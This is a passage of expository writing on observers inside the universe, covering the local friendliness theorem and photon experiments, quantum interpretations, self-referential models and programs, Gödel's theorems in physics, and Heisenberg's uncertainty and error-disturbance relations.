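Adding the two parts gives *S* ≤ 2 for each value of *c*. Without superdeterminism, both values of *c* are equally common whatever Alice and Bob choose, so the limit also holds across all runs. But quantum mechanics allows *S* to reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

The local friendliness theorem resembles John Bell's theorem of 1964, which physicists have tested many times. Bell's argument needs a further assumption, such as that two distant results are no longer correlated once we account for all the hidden factors behind them. Many physicists respond to Bell by rejecting this assumption, but that doesn't avoid the local friendliness theorem, because its proof uses only a result that Charlie actually observed. *An extended Wigner's friend no-go theorem inspired by generalized contextuality* (2025) therefore calls the theorem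 stronger than Bell's, if someone can carry out the experiment. Questioning probability theory doesn't help either, because Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022), in *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, proved a version that refers only to which results are possible.

### An experiment with photons as friends

Bong and colleagues used photons because nobody can erase a person's memory by reversing every particle in a laboratory. They produced pairs with entangled polarisations and sent each photon through a crystal that directs horizontally and vertically polarised light along different paths. The path recorded the polarisation, and this record served as the friend. To "ask Charlie", they moved a mirror into place to find out which path the photon had taken. To erase his memory, they removed the mirror, let the paths recombine and then measured the polarisation.

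Alice and Bob each had three settings, and the team typically counted about 91,000 photon pairs for each of the nine combinations. For these settings, local friendliness implies a set of 932 inequalities. The team varied a number *μ*, which is 1 for a fully entangled state and 0 for an unentangled mixture. At *μ* = 0.80 and 0.81, the results violated one of Bell's inequalities but satisfied all 932 local friendliness inequalities, which confirmed that local friendliness is the less demanding requirement. At *μ* = 0.87, the results violated a local friendliness inequality, and at the two highest values they violated one that is not among the basic limits set by Bell's theorem. Every result except the one at 0.81 was at least two standard deviations from the relevant limit.

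The numbers are convincing, but a photon's path is not a convincing observer, since it has only two possible values and no awareness. Bong and colleagues called the experiment a proof of principle and noted that such a violation implies either that one of the assumptions is false or that the system used as the friend isn't an observer. For a photon's path, the second explanation is easy to accept. The experiment also had some of the loopholes of early Bell tests, because the two sides were not far enough apart, the detectors missed many photons, and the experimenters did not choose the settings at random for each pair.

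A better friend would be a system that clearly observes things but can still be reversed. Bong and colleagues suggested an artificial intelligence running on a large quantum computer, and *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) discusses using such machines. Until an experiment with that kind of friend succeeds, we know from the theorem what would follow if quantum mechanics applied to observers, but not whether it does.

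### For whom did Charlie see a result?

Theories in which the quantum states of large objects physically collapse avoid the problem by predicting that no experiment with a genuine observer would violate the inequalities. Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, allows the violations and keeps Charlie's result as an absolute fact, but it violates locality. Some physicists would reject the assumption about free choices, although Bong and colleagues knew of no such theory that reproduced all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Three other well-known interpretations reject absoluteness in different ways.

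The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. Charlie sees "up" in one branch of the universe and "down" in another, so asking which result he really got is a mistake. Facts about results are relative to a branch, but a single quantum state describes all the branches together, and that state isn't relative to anyone. A believer in many worlds can therefore accept the theorem and still think that the universe has a complete, objective description.

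Rovelli's relational interpretation has no such overall state. Charlie's result is a fact relative to Charlie, and it has no value relative to Alice until she interacts with him. Since any physical interaction can count as a measurement, even a photon's path could be an observer. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) describes an argument of Brukner's against going this far. Consider a qubit, the simplest quantum system, as an observer of another qubit. With |+⟩ and |−⟩ as short for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, their entangled state can be written in two ways:

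(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / √2 = (|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩) / √2.

The observer seems to have recorded whether the other qubit is 0 or 1 if the state is written the first way, and whether it is + or − if the state is written the second way. To know both, the observer would need four perfectly distinguishable states to serve as records, but a qubit has only two. Something must determine which of the observer's states count as records, and this is much easier for a measuring device with a stable display than for a single qubit.

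If every result is relative, it is also unclear why Alice should expect Charlie to tell her what he actually saw. The principle that Adlam and Rovelli added guarantees that he will, provided his record has survived. Her result must therefore match his when she opens the door, but the principle doesn't apply if she erases his memory first. This guarantee lets scientists compare results, which their work depends on. But Adlam and Rovelli also take the principle to mean that results are facts for everyone, even though quantum states remain relative. If that includes the results Alice erases, then absoluteness is true, and by the proof above they must give up one of the other assumptions.

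QBism, which the physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack helped to develop, treats a quantum state as one person's expectations about what she will experience. When Alice assigns an entangled state to the laboratory, she is working out how to bet on what will happen to her if she acts on the laboratory in various ways. Charlie's result is his own experience, and it doesn't conflict with her bets. QBists don't deny that there is a world beyond the person betting, only that a quantum state describes it.

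If the relational interpretation without Adlam and Rovelli's principle is right, the totality claim is true in a stronger form than Ismael's, because even past results would not belong to one set of facts shared by all observers. But observers in a Bohmian universe are just as embedded, and there Charlie saw one result, which is the same for every observer. *The View from Within* uses Adlam's distinction between moderate views, on which observers have different perspectives on a world that also has a neutral description, and stronger views, on which all facts are relative. The world of pointers and particles fits the moderate kind, because an observer who can't read her pointers' momentum can't learn everything about an object's present state, even though the object has one.

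### Observers in closed universes

Recent work on quantum gravity gives observers a more surprising role. A closed universe is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a ball, so it can't be described from a distant boundary. The dimension of a quantum system's Hilbert space is the number of states that a perfect measurement could tell apart. This number is two for a bit and eight for the three-bit world. Several calculations suggested that it is only one for a closed universe, which is hard to reconcile with experience because nothing in a system with one state could be different from how it is.

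In January 2025, Daniel Harlow, Mykhaylo Usatyuk and Ying Zhao proposed that the calculation should include an observer whose records behave classically. The observer's experiences then fit a theory with about *e*<sup>*S*</sup> distinguishable states, where *S* measures how many independent parts the observer has. There are about 22,000 states if *S* is 10, and about 10⁴³ if *S* is 100. The description is approximate, but its errors shrink exponentially as *S* grows. The same month, Ahmed Abdalla, Stefano Antonini and colleagues also found that including an observer produces many states, but in their version the number grows exponentially as gravity gets weaker.

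This disagreement affects how much the description depends on the observer. In the first proposal, a larger observer has a richer quantum theory of the same universe, but no observer's theory is exact. In the second, an observer must be present, but its size doesn't limit the description. In both, an observer is just a physical system that keeps records, and it need not be conscious.

Other physicists questioned whether the observer needs a special rule. Later in 2025, Yasunori Nomura and Tomonori Ugajin argued that quantum gravity can make predictions in a closed universe without one. Any physical observer has access to only part of the universe, and averaging over the rest restores ordinary probabilities, with errors that shrink exponentially as the inaccessible part gets larger. Netta Engelhardt and Elliott Gesteau raised a more basic doubt. Using the best-understood theory of quantum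 gravity, which describes a space through the physics at its boundary, they found evidence that closed universes may not have an ordinary classical spacetime for an observer to live in.

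## Can a model contain itself, and does Gödel's theorem forbid it?

A model of everything has to include itself. That seems to require a model of the model, then a model of that, and so on without end. Some physicists also argue from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem that no theory of the whole universe can be complete if the theorists are part of it.

### A map of England in England

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Josiah Royce described the regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined leveling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of England, showing every mark on the country's surface. The map is one of those marks, so it must contain a smaller map of England, which must contain a smaller one still. If the series ended in a map with no map inside it, the original map would be imperfect.

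The maps shrink quickly. Suppose we map a straight road 100 kilometres long at one hundredth of its size, and lay the map along the road from kilometre 60 to kilometre 61. The map is a kilometre long, the map inside it is 10 metres, and the next is 10 centimetres. The eighth map would be smaller than an atom.

Royce did not think the endless series was a contradiction. He borrowed a definition from the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who called a collection infinite if we can pair all its members, one to one, with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because we can pair them with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. A perfect map would pair every point of England with a point on one patch of English ground. This is possible if England has infinitely many points, but not if it consists of a finite number of smallest parts, because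 the patch would have too few of them.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the same idea some thirty years before he discussed it in *Degenerate Thirdness*. He noticed that exactly one point lies inside all the maps, and that this point represents itself. On our road, the map shows kilometre *x* at kilometre 60 + *x*/100, so we need

*x* = 60 + *x*/100,

which gives *x* ≈ 60.6. This is a fixed point, like a forecast that comes true once it is published. Peirce compared it to pure self-consciousness, but added that it is only one point on the map and not a complete representation of anything else.

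Royce's map lies on the ground it depicts and has to show everything there at once, including itself. Most models only have to answer questions, which they can do by calculating things they don't display. This removes the regress, although a model may still need more memory than its world can provide, or take too long to run.

### Programs that print themselves

It might seem that a program could print its own text only if it contained a copy of that text, which would have to contain another copy. The following instruction shows how to avoid this:

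Write out these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words only need to describe the first half, because we produce the second half by copying those words and adding quotation marks. Using the same words both as an instruction and as text to copy avoids the regress.

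Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a program in the language Python that works in the same way. A slightly shorter version is

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template, and `%r` marks a gap in it. The last command fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which is the whole line.

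In the late 1940s, John von Neumann designed a machine that reproduces itself by the same method. It floats among spare parts and has three components: a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The machine's blueprint describes these components but not the blueprint itself. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The design showed that a machine can copy itself without destroying the original, which people had argued was impossible.

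The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a general result, his second recursion theorem. Let *f* be any computable method for turning one program into another. Kleene proved that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). To construct *e*, let *h*(*x*) be the program that runs *x* with the text of *x* as its input, and then runs whatever program comes out. Let *v* be a program that turns any text *x* into *f*(*h*(*x*)), and let *e* = *h*(*v*). When we run *e*, the computer runs *v* on the text of *v* and gets *f*(*h*(*v*)), which is *f*(*e*). Then it runs *f*(*e*).

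If *f* turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, then *e* prints its own text. More generally, a programmer can write a program that obtains its own complete text and then performs any computation on it, such as counting the letters.

Applying a program to its own text is also the central step in a diagonal argument, but Kleene got a fixed point and not a contradiction because a program doesn't have to give an answer. Suppose that *f* turns each program into one that gives the opposite answer. Some program *e* still behaves like *f*(*e*), but it runs forever without answering. Similarly, the computer in Ismael's example could avoid a false answer only by leaving its screen blank. A program can therefore describe itself, but this doesn't help it answer a question that its own answer will falsify.

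### Fitting a world into a memory

A program that knows its own text may still have too little memory to describe everything else. Breuer's three-bit world had twice as many states as its apparatus had readings, and the mismatch is much worse in larger worlds. If a notebook makes up 10 bits of a 30-bit universe and each notebook state describes one state of the universe, its 2¹⁰ states can describe only about one in a million of the universe's 2³⁰ states. A cleverer code could change which states the notebook can describe, but it couldn't increase their number.

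Abbreviations don't help with most worlds either. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> descriptions shorter than *n* − 10 bits. So fewer than one pattern in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits, even if *n* is a trillion.

However, our universe may be one of the exceptions. Suppose a long row of white cells has one black cell in the middle. At every tick of a clock, each cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. After a million ticks, the pattern is about two million cells wide, but the rule, the starting row and the number of ticks are enough to describe it. If our universe has simple laws and had a simple beginning, a small book might hold a complete description of it, including the book itself.

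This possibility depends on physics. If some quantum events are truly random, their results almost certainly have no short description, and a complete record would have to list them. A short description of everything may also not help much in finding a particular thing. A few words can describe the set of all 1,000-digit numbers, but picking out one of them usually takes about 1,000 digits. Someone with a short description of a vast universe might similarly need a lot of extra information to find herself in it.

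A detailed model also needs energy. In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), the physicist Stephen Hawking pointed out that we store information in arrangements of particles, and that each particle confined to a region has some minimum energy. If we put too much information in one region, the energy makes the region collapse into a black hole. Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein had found that the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area, not its volume. So a spherical memory with twice the radius can hold at most four times as much information, even though it has eight times the volume. This severely limits a model that lists everything, but doesn't affect one that fits in a small book.

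### Simulating oneself takes time

Someone with a short description of the universe still has to work out what will happen. They can often take a shortcut, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse without following every atom in the Moon. But when a computer simulates itself in full detail, the simulation always falls behind the computer.

Suppose a computer needs 10 steps to simulate one step of its own operation. After 1,000 steps, it has simulated its first 100. During those 100 steps, it was simulating its first 10, and during those 10 it was simulating its first one. The simulations are nested like Royce's maps, but each lags behind the one that contains it, so after 1,000 steps there are only three rather than infinitely many.

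David Wolpert proved a general version of this in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024). He considers a universe made up of a computer and its surroundings. He assumes that some computer program could calculate how this universe changes, and that the computer inside it can run any program. He then uses Kleene's theorem to prove that the universe can simulate itself. For any future time *t*, there is a program that will calculate the exact state of the whole universe at *t*, including the computer running it, whatever the surroundings are like at the start.

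But the calculation always finishes after *t*. To see why, suppose that it finished by *t*. The computer's memory at *t*, which we can call *n*, would then contain a description of the surroundings, *w*, and a description of the memory itself:

*n* = ⟨*w*, *n*⟩.

The text on the right is longer than *n*, because it contains *n* and at least one bit about the surroundings. No finite text is longer than itself, so the computer can't have finished.

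Wolpert gives an example that makes self-simulation seem less mysterious. At nine o'clock, a laptop records the exact state of everything around it, and we then isolate the laptop. It does nothing but count until ten, so its own state at ten is easy to work out. After ten, it uses the nine o'clock record to calculate the state of its surroundings at ten. When it finishes, perhaps at eleven, it has a complete description of the universe as it was at ten. Wolpert considers this a mild form of cheating, and shows how a computer could calculate continually instead of waiting, though it would still be describing the past. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, recalls Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes far longer to write his autobiography than to live the events in it.

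This result is consistent with Wolpert's earlier proof that no device can answer every question about its universe. Suppose that at eleven the laptop has to answer whether the ten o'clock state would lead it to answer "no". Even if it has calculated that state in full, it must also work out its own answer, and it can't finish a full simulation of itself up to eleven by then.

Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets his assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the computer can always get more memory while its surroundings remain finite. Real computers are much smaller than their surroundings, so his theorem removes the regress but doesn't make the storage problem easier. The delay applies only to a complete simulation, so a computer can still predict that it will be on the same desk tomorrow.

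### What Gödel and Tarski proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. In Wolchover (2026), *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the science writer Natalie Wolchover explains that Gödel proved that no formal system of mathematics can be complete. More exactly, Gödel's first theorem covers any system that meets three conditions:

- It is consistent, so its axioms don't lead to a contradiction.
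- A computer could check whether any given series of steps is a valid proof.
- It includes enough of the arithmetic of whole numbers, with both addition and multiplication.

Every such system has an arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem needs all three conditions. We can prove anything from inconsistent axioms. If we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be complete, but no computer could check which statements were axioms. If we leave out multiplication, the remaining arithmetic has a complete set of axioms.

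Gödel gave every formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence *G* that amounts to "*G* has no proof in this system". *G* refers to itself in much the same way as an instruction that reproduces its own text when followed. If the system proved *G*, it would also prove that *G* has a proof, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That contradicts *G*, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove *G*, which means that *G* is true. J. Barkley Rosser later modified the sentence so that a consistent system can't disprove it either.

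We can add *G* as a new axiom, but the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Every arithmetical statement is provable in some system, just as every question in Wolpert's theory can be answered by some device. A system of this kind also can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved a related result, that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. If one did, we could use it to construct the liar sentence within arithmetic. Svozil quotes a letter in which Gödel called this result the "true reason" why arithmetic has undecidable sentences.

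However, people can define truth for arithmetic in a richer language, and they don't have to leave the universe to use one. Tarski's theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that people inside the universe can describe it truly, although no single language like that of arithmetic will let them define truth for all of its own sentences.

### Hawking's analogy

Hawking had once expected physicists to find a complete theory soon, and in his 2002 lecture he explained why he had changed his mind. He began by arguing that physical theories use mathematics, so if some mathematical results can't be proved, the outcomes of some physical problems can't be predicted. His example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The corresponding physical problem is whether someone can always divide an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which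 can form a rectangle. With 10 blocks, piles of 3 and 7 work.

Hawking said he did not mean this kind of unpredictability, because for any particular number of blocks we can settle the matter by trying every division. His main argument was that we and our models are part of the universe we describe. "We are not angels, who view the universe from the outside," he said. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, so we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete.

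He presented this as an analogy, not a proof. The analogy is weak because self-reference alone is harmless. The self-printing program refers to its own text and still works. Gödel needed a sentence about its own unprovability in a particular system. A physics textbook is a physical object that obeys the laws printed in it, but that doesn't give us such a sentence.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (Ben-Ya'acov, 2019) develops Hawking's argument. Ben-Ya'acov accepts that Newton's mechanics could be complete, because it treats the observer as an outside witness, but a universal theory must include observers and their observations. He argues that when we observe our own observations, physics refers to itself, so Gödel's theorem should apply. Adding new principles wouldn't help, because the enlarged theory would be incomplete too. He also holds that an incomplete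 theory can't be deterministic.

A year later, in *Observers, observations and referencing in physics theories*, Ben-Ya'acov (2020) conceded that physics so far has no counterpart of Gödel's sentence, and that self-reference is necessary for a paradox but not sufficient. If Pat says "What Quinn says is true" and Quinn says "What Pat says is true", there is no contradiction. There is also none if each calls the other's statement false, since one of them can be right. But if Pat calls Quinn's statement true and Quinn calls Pat's false, the result is a paradox. Ben-Ya'acov still argues that a theory that allows self-reference will also allow the paradoxical kind.

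That is doubtful in physics. The box that flashes the opposite colour to any forecast comes about as close as a machine can to contradicting what someone says about it. But the theory of its wiring is complete, because it implies what the box will do after any forecast.

Incompleteness doesn't imply indeterminism either. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in a formal system and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program will run forever, but by Gödel's second theorem the system can't prove that the program never stops. Even so, each step of the program fully determines the next.

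### An argument against computable theories

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) try to make the argument rigorous. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system and assume that it is consistent, has a finite or at least computable list of axioms, and can express arithmetic, which physicists will need for calculations. Gödel's theorem then implies that the theory leaves some true statements unproved. They suggest that these include facts about the exact microscopic state of a black hole, and conclude that no purely computable theory can be complete.

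They propose to fill the gap with a "Meta-Theory of Everything". This adds a label, *T*, for true statements and a list of statements that carry it. No algorithm could generate that list. They also argue that the universe can't be a computer simulation, because a simulation would run an algorithm and so leave out the truths that only *T* covers.

They are right that a final theory that meets their conditions won't prove every true statement of arithmetic. But they define a true statement as one that is true of the whole numbers, and Gödel's theorem gives them only an unprovable statement of that kind. They don't use the theorem to derive one about a black hole.

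Faizal and colleagues also appeal to a theorem of Gregory Chaitin about complexity, where the complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that beyond some limit, a system can't prove that a particular text is that complex. They read the theorem too strongly, as implying that no system can decide a sentence whose complexity is above a certain limit. If *N* is a number with a million random digits, the sentence "*N* = *N*", with the digits written out, is extremely complex but trivial to prove.

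The argument about simulation is mistaken because running a process doesn't require being able to prove everything about it. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game from any finite pattern for as many steps as time allows. Similarly, a computer could simulate a universe step by step without being able to answer every question about that universe's eventual fate.

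Labelling the truths with *T* doesn't give anyone a way to find them. Faizal and colleagues rely here on J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see that Gödel's sentence is true although a computer can't prove it. But we know that the sentence is true only if we know that the axioms are consistent, and a computer can also prove that the sentence is true *if* they are consistent. Wolpert takes the opposite view of physics. He writes that nobody has proposed an experiment in which we would know a closed system's exact initial state and still be unable, even in theory, to compute what we will measure. Physicists have found uncomputable properties of some systems, but he says that nobody could measure them.

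### Can the laws be complete if arithmetic isn't?

The logicians Solomon Feferman and Torkel Franzén both rejected the inference from Gödel's theorem to physics. They held that unprovable statements about numbers don't show that any law of nature is missing. In a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, Read (2008) points to Franzén's discussion and notes that the theorem guarantees incompleteness only in a theory's arithmetical part. For example, a book containing the rules of chess and the axioms of arithmetic is, as a whole, an incomplete theory by Gödel's theorem, but it doesn't follow that a rule of chess is missing.

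Gödel's theorem does not apply to some rich theories. Tarski showed that elementary geometry, which covers points, lines and distances, is complete, and that an algorithm can decide every statement in it. The same is true of the basic algebra of the real numbers. The theorem does not apply there, even though the real numbers include the whole numbers, because no formula in the language of that algebra distinguishes the whole numbers from the other real numbers.

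Relying on physics being like geometry would be unwise, because physicists count particles and engineers build computers out of them. A theory that could describe computers with unlimited memory would have to cover questions about whether their programs ever stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can answer all of these. The argument from chess is better because it holds even if physics includes arithmetic. According to Svozil, Gödel did not believe that his theorems mattered to physics, though the physicist John Wheeler suspected that Einstein had influenced Gödel.

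### The undecidable spectral gap

The best case for Gödel's relevance to physics comes from a problem about materials. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. For larger and larger pieces of a material, the gap may stay above some fixed size or shrink toward zero, and this affects how the material behaves at very low temperatures.

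Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, describes how Toby Cubitt and his colleagues linked the question of whether a material has a gap to Turing's problem in 2015. For any computer program, they could specify forces between neighbouring particles on an infinite grid so that whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. An algorithm that could determine this for every such material would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists. If we choose the program that searches for a contradiction in our axioms, we get a single imaginary material for which we can't prove from those axioms whether it has a gap.

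But physicists know every law that governs this material, because they wrote them. Given enough time, they can also calculate the energies of any finite piece, but they can't always derive what happens in the infinite limit. Kiefer notes that the proof depends on that limit, and that a gap can appear or disappear at sizes too large for any general method to compute. A material might seem to have no gap in every sample we could ever test and still acquire one in a larger sample. That would be an important practical limit on prediction, but we could still have the right laws.

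Kiefer suggests that the same result makes it undecidable whether the theory of the strong nuclear force explains why we never find a quark on its own. This doesn't follow, because a problem can be undecidable in general and easy in particular cases. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but a program that only prints one word will stop. Faizal and colleagues make a similar mistake. No algorithm can decide for every system whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium, and they infer that any account of how ordinary space and time emerge by such settling must include steps that no computer can follow. But the systems that give rise to space and time may be among those for which the question is easy to decide.

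Kiefer's main conclusion is that we can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless space and time are made of discrete units. Even if he is right, a theory could be final without our knowing it.

None of these results depends on the physicist being part of the universe. Alexei, who is outside his video game, could have the game's complete code and still have no general method for telling whether a pattern on the screen will ever disappear. If he used a formal system to prove things about the game, Gödel's theorem would apply to that system just as it does to Emmy's.

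## Does Heisenberg's uncertainty principle support the argument?

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle seems closer to the embedded observer's problem than Gödel's theorem does, because it concerns physical observation. The sceptic uses it as an analogy. To see an electron, we have to bounce light off it, and the light knocks it off course. Similarly, the sceptic argues, anyone inside the world has to interact with things to learn about them, so they can never know them as they were before.

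### Players and spectators

Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr both encouraged this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001) quotes Heisenberg's 1927 remark that a particle's path "comes into being only because we observe it". He later wrote that we never observe nature in itself, only nature as it responds to our questions. He also liked to repeat Bohr's saying that we are both players and spectators in the drama of existence.

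Bohr also compared quantum mechanics with relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory*, he thought that a particle's properties depend on the experimental arrangement much as simultaneity depends on an observer's motion, and he called all physical phenomena "subjective" in this sense. But the comparison gives sceptics little support, because observers in relative motion can calculate what each of them will measure.

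Bohr saw parallels in biology and psychology, and other writers extended the idea to society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper stated the social version on behalf of opponents he went on to criticise. According to this version, scientists always belong to the same world as the things they study, and this matters most in the social sciences, where a prediction can affect what it predicts. People now use "observer effect" for anything from workers behaving differently when they know someone is watching to news coverage influencing politics. Some have used the uncertainty principle to argue for free will or for God's influence on the world, though the encyclopedia article *Uncertainty Principle* reports that Catholic philosophers are wary of such arguments.

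### Heisenberg's microscope

A microscope can't show details much smaller than the wavelength of the light it uses, so in 1927 Heisenberg imagined locating an electron with gamma rays, which have very short wavelengths. Light comes in packets called photons, and a photon with a shorter wavelength carries more momentum, so the electron recoils more when the photon bounces off it. The more precisely we locate the electron, the more we change its momentum. Heisenberg estimated that the imprecision in position multiplied by the change in momentum is roughly *h*, Planck's constant.

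Bohr saw the paper only after Heisenberg had sent it to the publisher, and he found a gap in it. A change in momentum does no harm if we know how large it was, because we can subtract it. The argument works only if we can't determine the change in the same experiment. Heisenberg repaired it in his Chicago lectures of 1930. If the lens collects light over an angle *ε*, the smallest detail it can show is about *λ*/sin *ε*, where *λ* is the wavelength. We know that the photon entered the lens, but not in which direction within that angle, so the electron's recoil is uncertain by about *h* sin *ε*/*λ*. Multiplying the two gives

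(*λ*/sin *ε*) × (*h* sin *ε*/*λ*) = *h*.

A narrower lens would tell us more about the recoil, but it would blur the image by the same factor.

Bohr came to dislike talk of "disturbing" a phenomenon by observing it, or of creating its properties by measuring them. He thought the conditions that give "position" a meaning exclude those that give "momentum" a meaning. Measuring position requires an instrument fixed rigidly to the laboratory, while measuring momentum requires one with a part that is free to recoil. On this view, it is a mistake to imagine that an electron had both an exact position and an exact momentum until a measurement disturbed one of them.

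Heisenberg also rejected the claim that we can never know how things were. If we know an electron's momentum and then measure its position exactly, we can calculate where it was earlier, so we know both quantities for that period more precisely than the relation seems to allow. "The uncertainty relation does not hold for the past," he said. Nobody can use this calculated past to predict what the electron will do next, and he thought it a matter of taste whether to call it real. The sceptic's analogy is about what we can find out afterwards, but Heisenberg was concerned with prediction.

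### A limit on states

Later in 1927, Earle Kennard proved an exact relation:

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*/2.

Here *ħ* is *h*/2π, or about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the standard deviations of position and momentum, which measure the spread of the results. To test the relation, we prepare many electrons in the same way, then measure the position of half of them and the momentum of the rest. In *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, Busch, Lahti and Werner (2013) emphasise that no particle in this test undergoes both measurements. The position measurements therefore can't have caused the spread in momentum. No method of preparing electrons makes both spreads as small as we like, even if nothing disturbs the electrons afterwards.

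Quantum mechanics describes an electron with a wave, and the electron's momentum depends on the wavelength. A long, regular wave has a definite wavelength but no definite location. To make a short pulse, we have to add waves of many wavelengths, and so of many momenta. Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026), in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty*, point out that ordinary signals have a similar limit. A very short click, for example, has no definite pitch, and this isn't caused by a listener disturbing it.

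If an electron's position has a spread of 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom, its momentum must have a spread of at least 5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ kilogram-metres per second. Since the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, its velocity must have a spread of at least 580 kilometres per second. For a one-gram weight with a position spread of one micrometre, the minimum velocity spread is only 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ metres per second. At that speed, the weight would take the age of the universe to move 23 nanometres. Both objects and anyone who measures them are inside the universe, but only the electron's uncertainty is large enough to notice.

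Kennard's relation leaves open whether the electron has an exact position and momentum that we can't know. Heisenberg and Bohr thought the electron doesn't have them. If so, Laplace's demon couldn't know them either, because there would be nothing more to know. In Bohmian mechanics, the electron has both, although nobody can prepare a group of electrons with smaller spreads than the relation allows. Bohmian mechanics is the most favourable case for the sceptic, since an outsider might know something that no insider could. But it would support the incompleteness claim and not the perspective claim, because everyone who prepared electrons in the same way would find the same spreads.

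### Correcting for a disturbance

Measurements do often disturb things, but we can often correct for it. Suppose we put a thermometer at 20 °C into 100 grams of water at 50 °C, and that warming the thermometer takes as much heat as warming 1 gram of water. They settle at

(100 × 50 + 1 × 20) / 101 ≈ 49.7 °C.

The thermometer correctly shows the water's present temperature, which is lower than it was. But the heat that the water lost equals the heat that the thermometer gained, so if *T* is the original temperature,

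100 × (*T* − 49.7) = 1 × (49.7 − 20),

which gives *T* ≈ 50.0 °C. We only had to know the thermometer's starting temperature and how much heat it absorbs. We didn't have to leave the universe, or even the kitchen.

This kind of correction is harder in quantum mechanics, because the instrument obeys the uncertainty relation too. Kosugi (2026), in *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements*, uses a model of John von Neumann's that shows why. A pointer with position *X* and momentum *P* interacts with an electron, and a number *g* represents the strength of the interaction. The pointer moves to *X* + *gx*, and the electron's momentum changes from *p* to *p* − *gP*. To work out *x* from the pointer, we need to know *X*, so our estimate of *x* has an error of about Δ*X*/*g*. To correct for the change in *p*, we need to know *P*, which leaves an error of about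 *g*Δ*P*. Multiplying the errors gives

(Δ*X*/*g*) × (*g*Δ*P*) = Δ*X* Δ*P* ≥ *ħ*/2.

A stronger interaction measures the electron's position more precisely but disturbs its momentum more. The position itself doesn't change in this model. So "observing changes what is observed" isn't quite right even here, because measuring one quantity disturbs a different one.

### The dispute over error and disturbance

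Not every quantum measurement works like von Neumann's. In the 1980s, physicists debated whether a trade-off of this kind limited the sensitivity of gravitational-wave detectors. Horace Yuen proposed a way round the supposed limit, and Masanao Ozawa found an interaction that would achieve it. Ozawa, in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*, later proved a more general inequality. Write *ε* for the typical difference between the instrument's reading and the electron's position before the measurement, and *η* for the typical change in its momentum. Then

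*εη* + *ε*Δ*p* + Δ*x* *η* ≥ *ħ*/2.

To derive it, write the reading as *x* + *N* and the final momentum as *p* + *D*, where *N* is the noise and *D* is the disturbance. In quantum mechanics, the order in which we multiply two quantities can matter, and [*A*, *B*] stands for the difference *AB* − *BA*. The reading belongs to the instrument and the final momentum belongs to the electron, so for them the order doesn't matter:

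[*x* + *N*, *p* + *D*] = [*x*, *p*] + [*N*, *D*] + [*N*, *p*] + [*x*, *D*] = 0.

Since [*x*, *p*] = *iħ*, the other three terms must add up to −*iħ*. H. P. Robertson's 1929 generalization of Kennard's relation limits the size of each term's average to twice the product of the spreads of the two quantities in it. Adding these three limits and dividing by 2 gives Ozawa's inequality.

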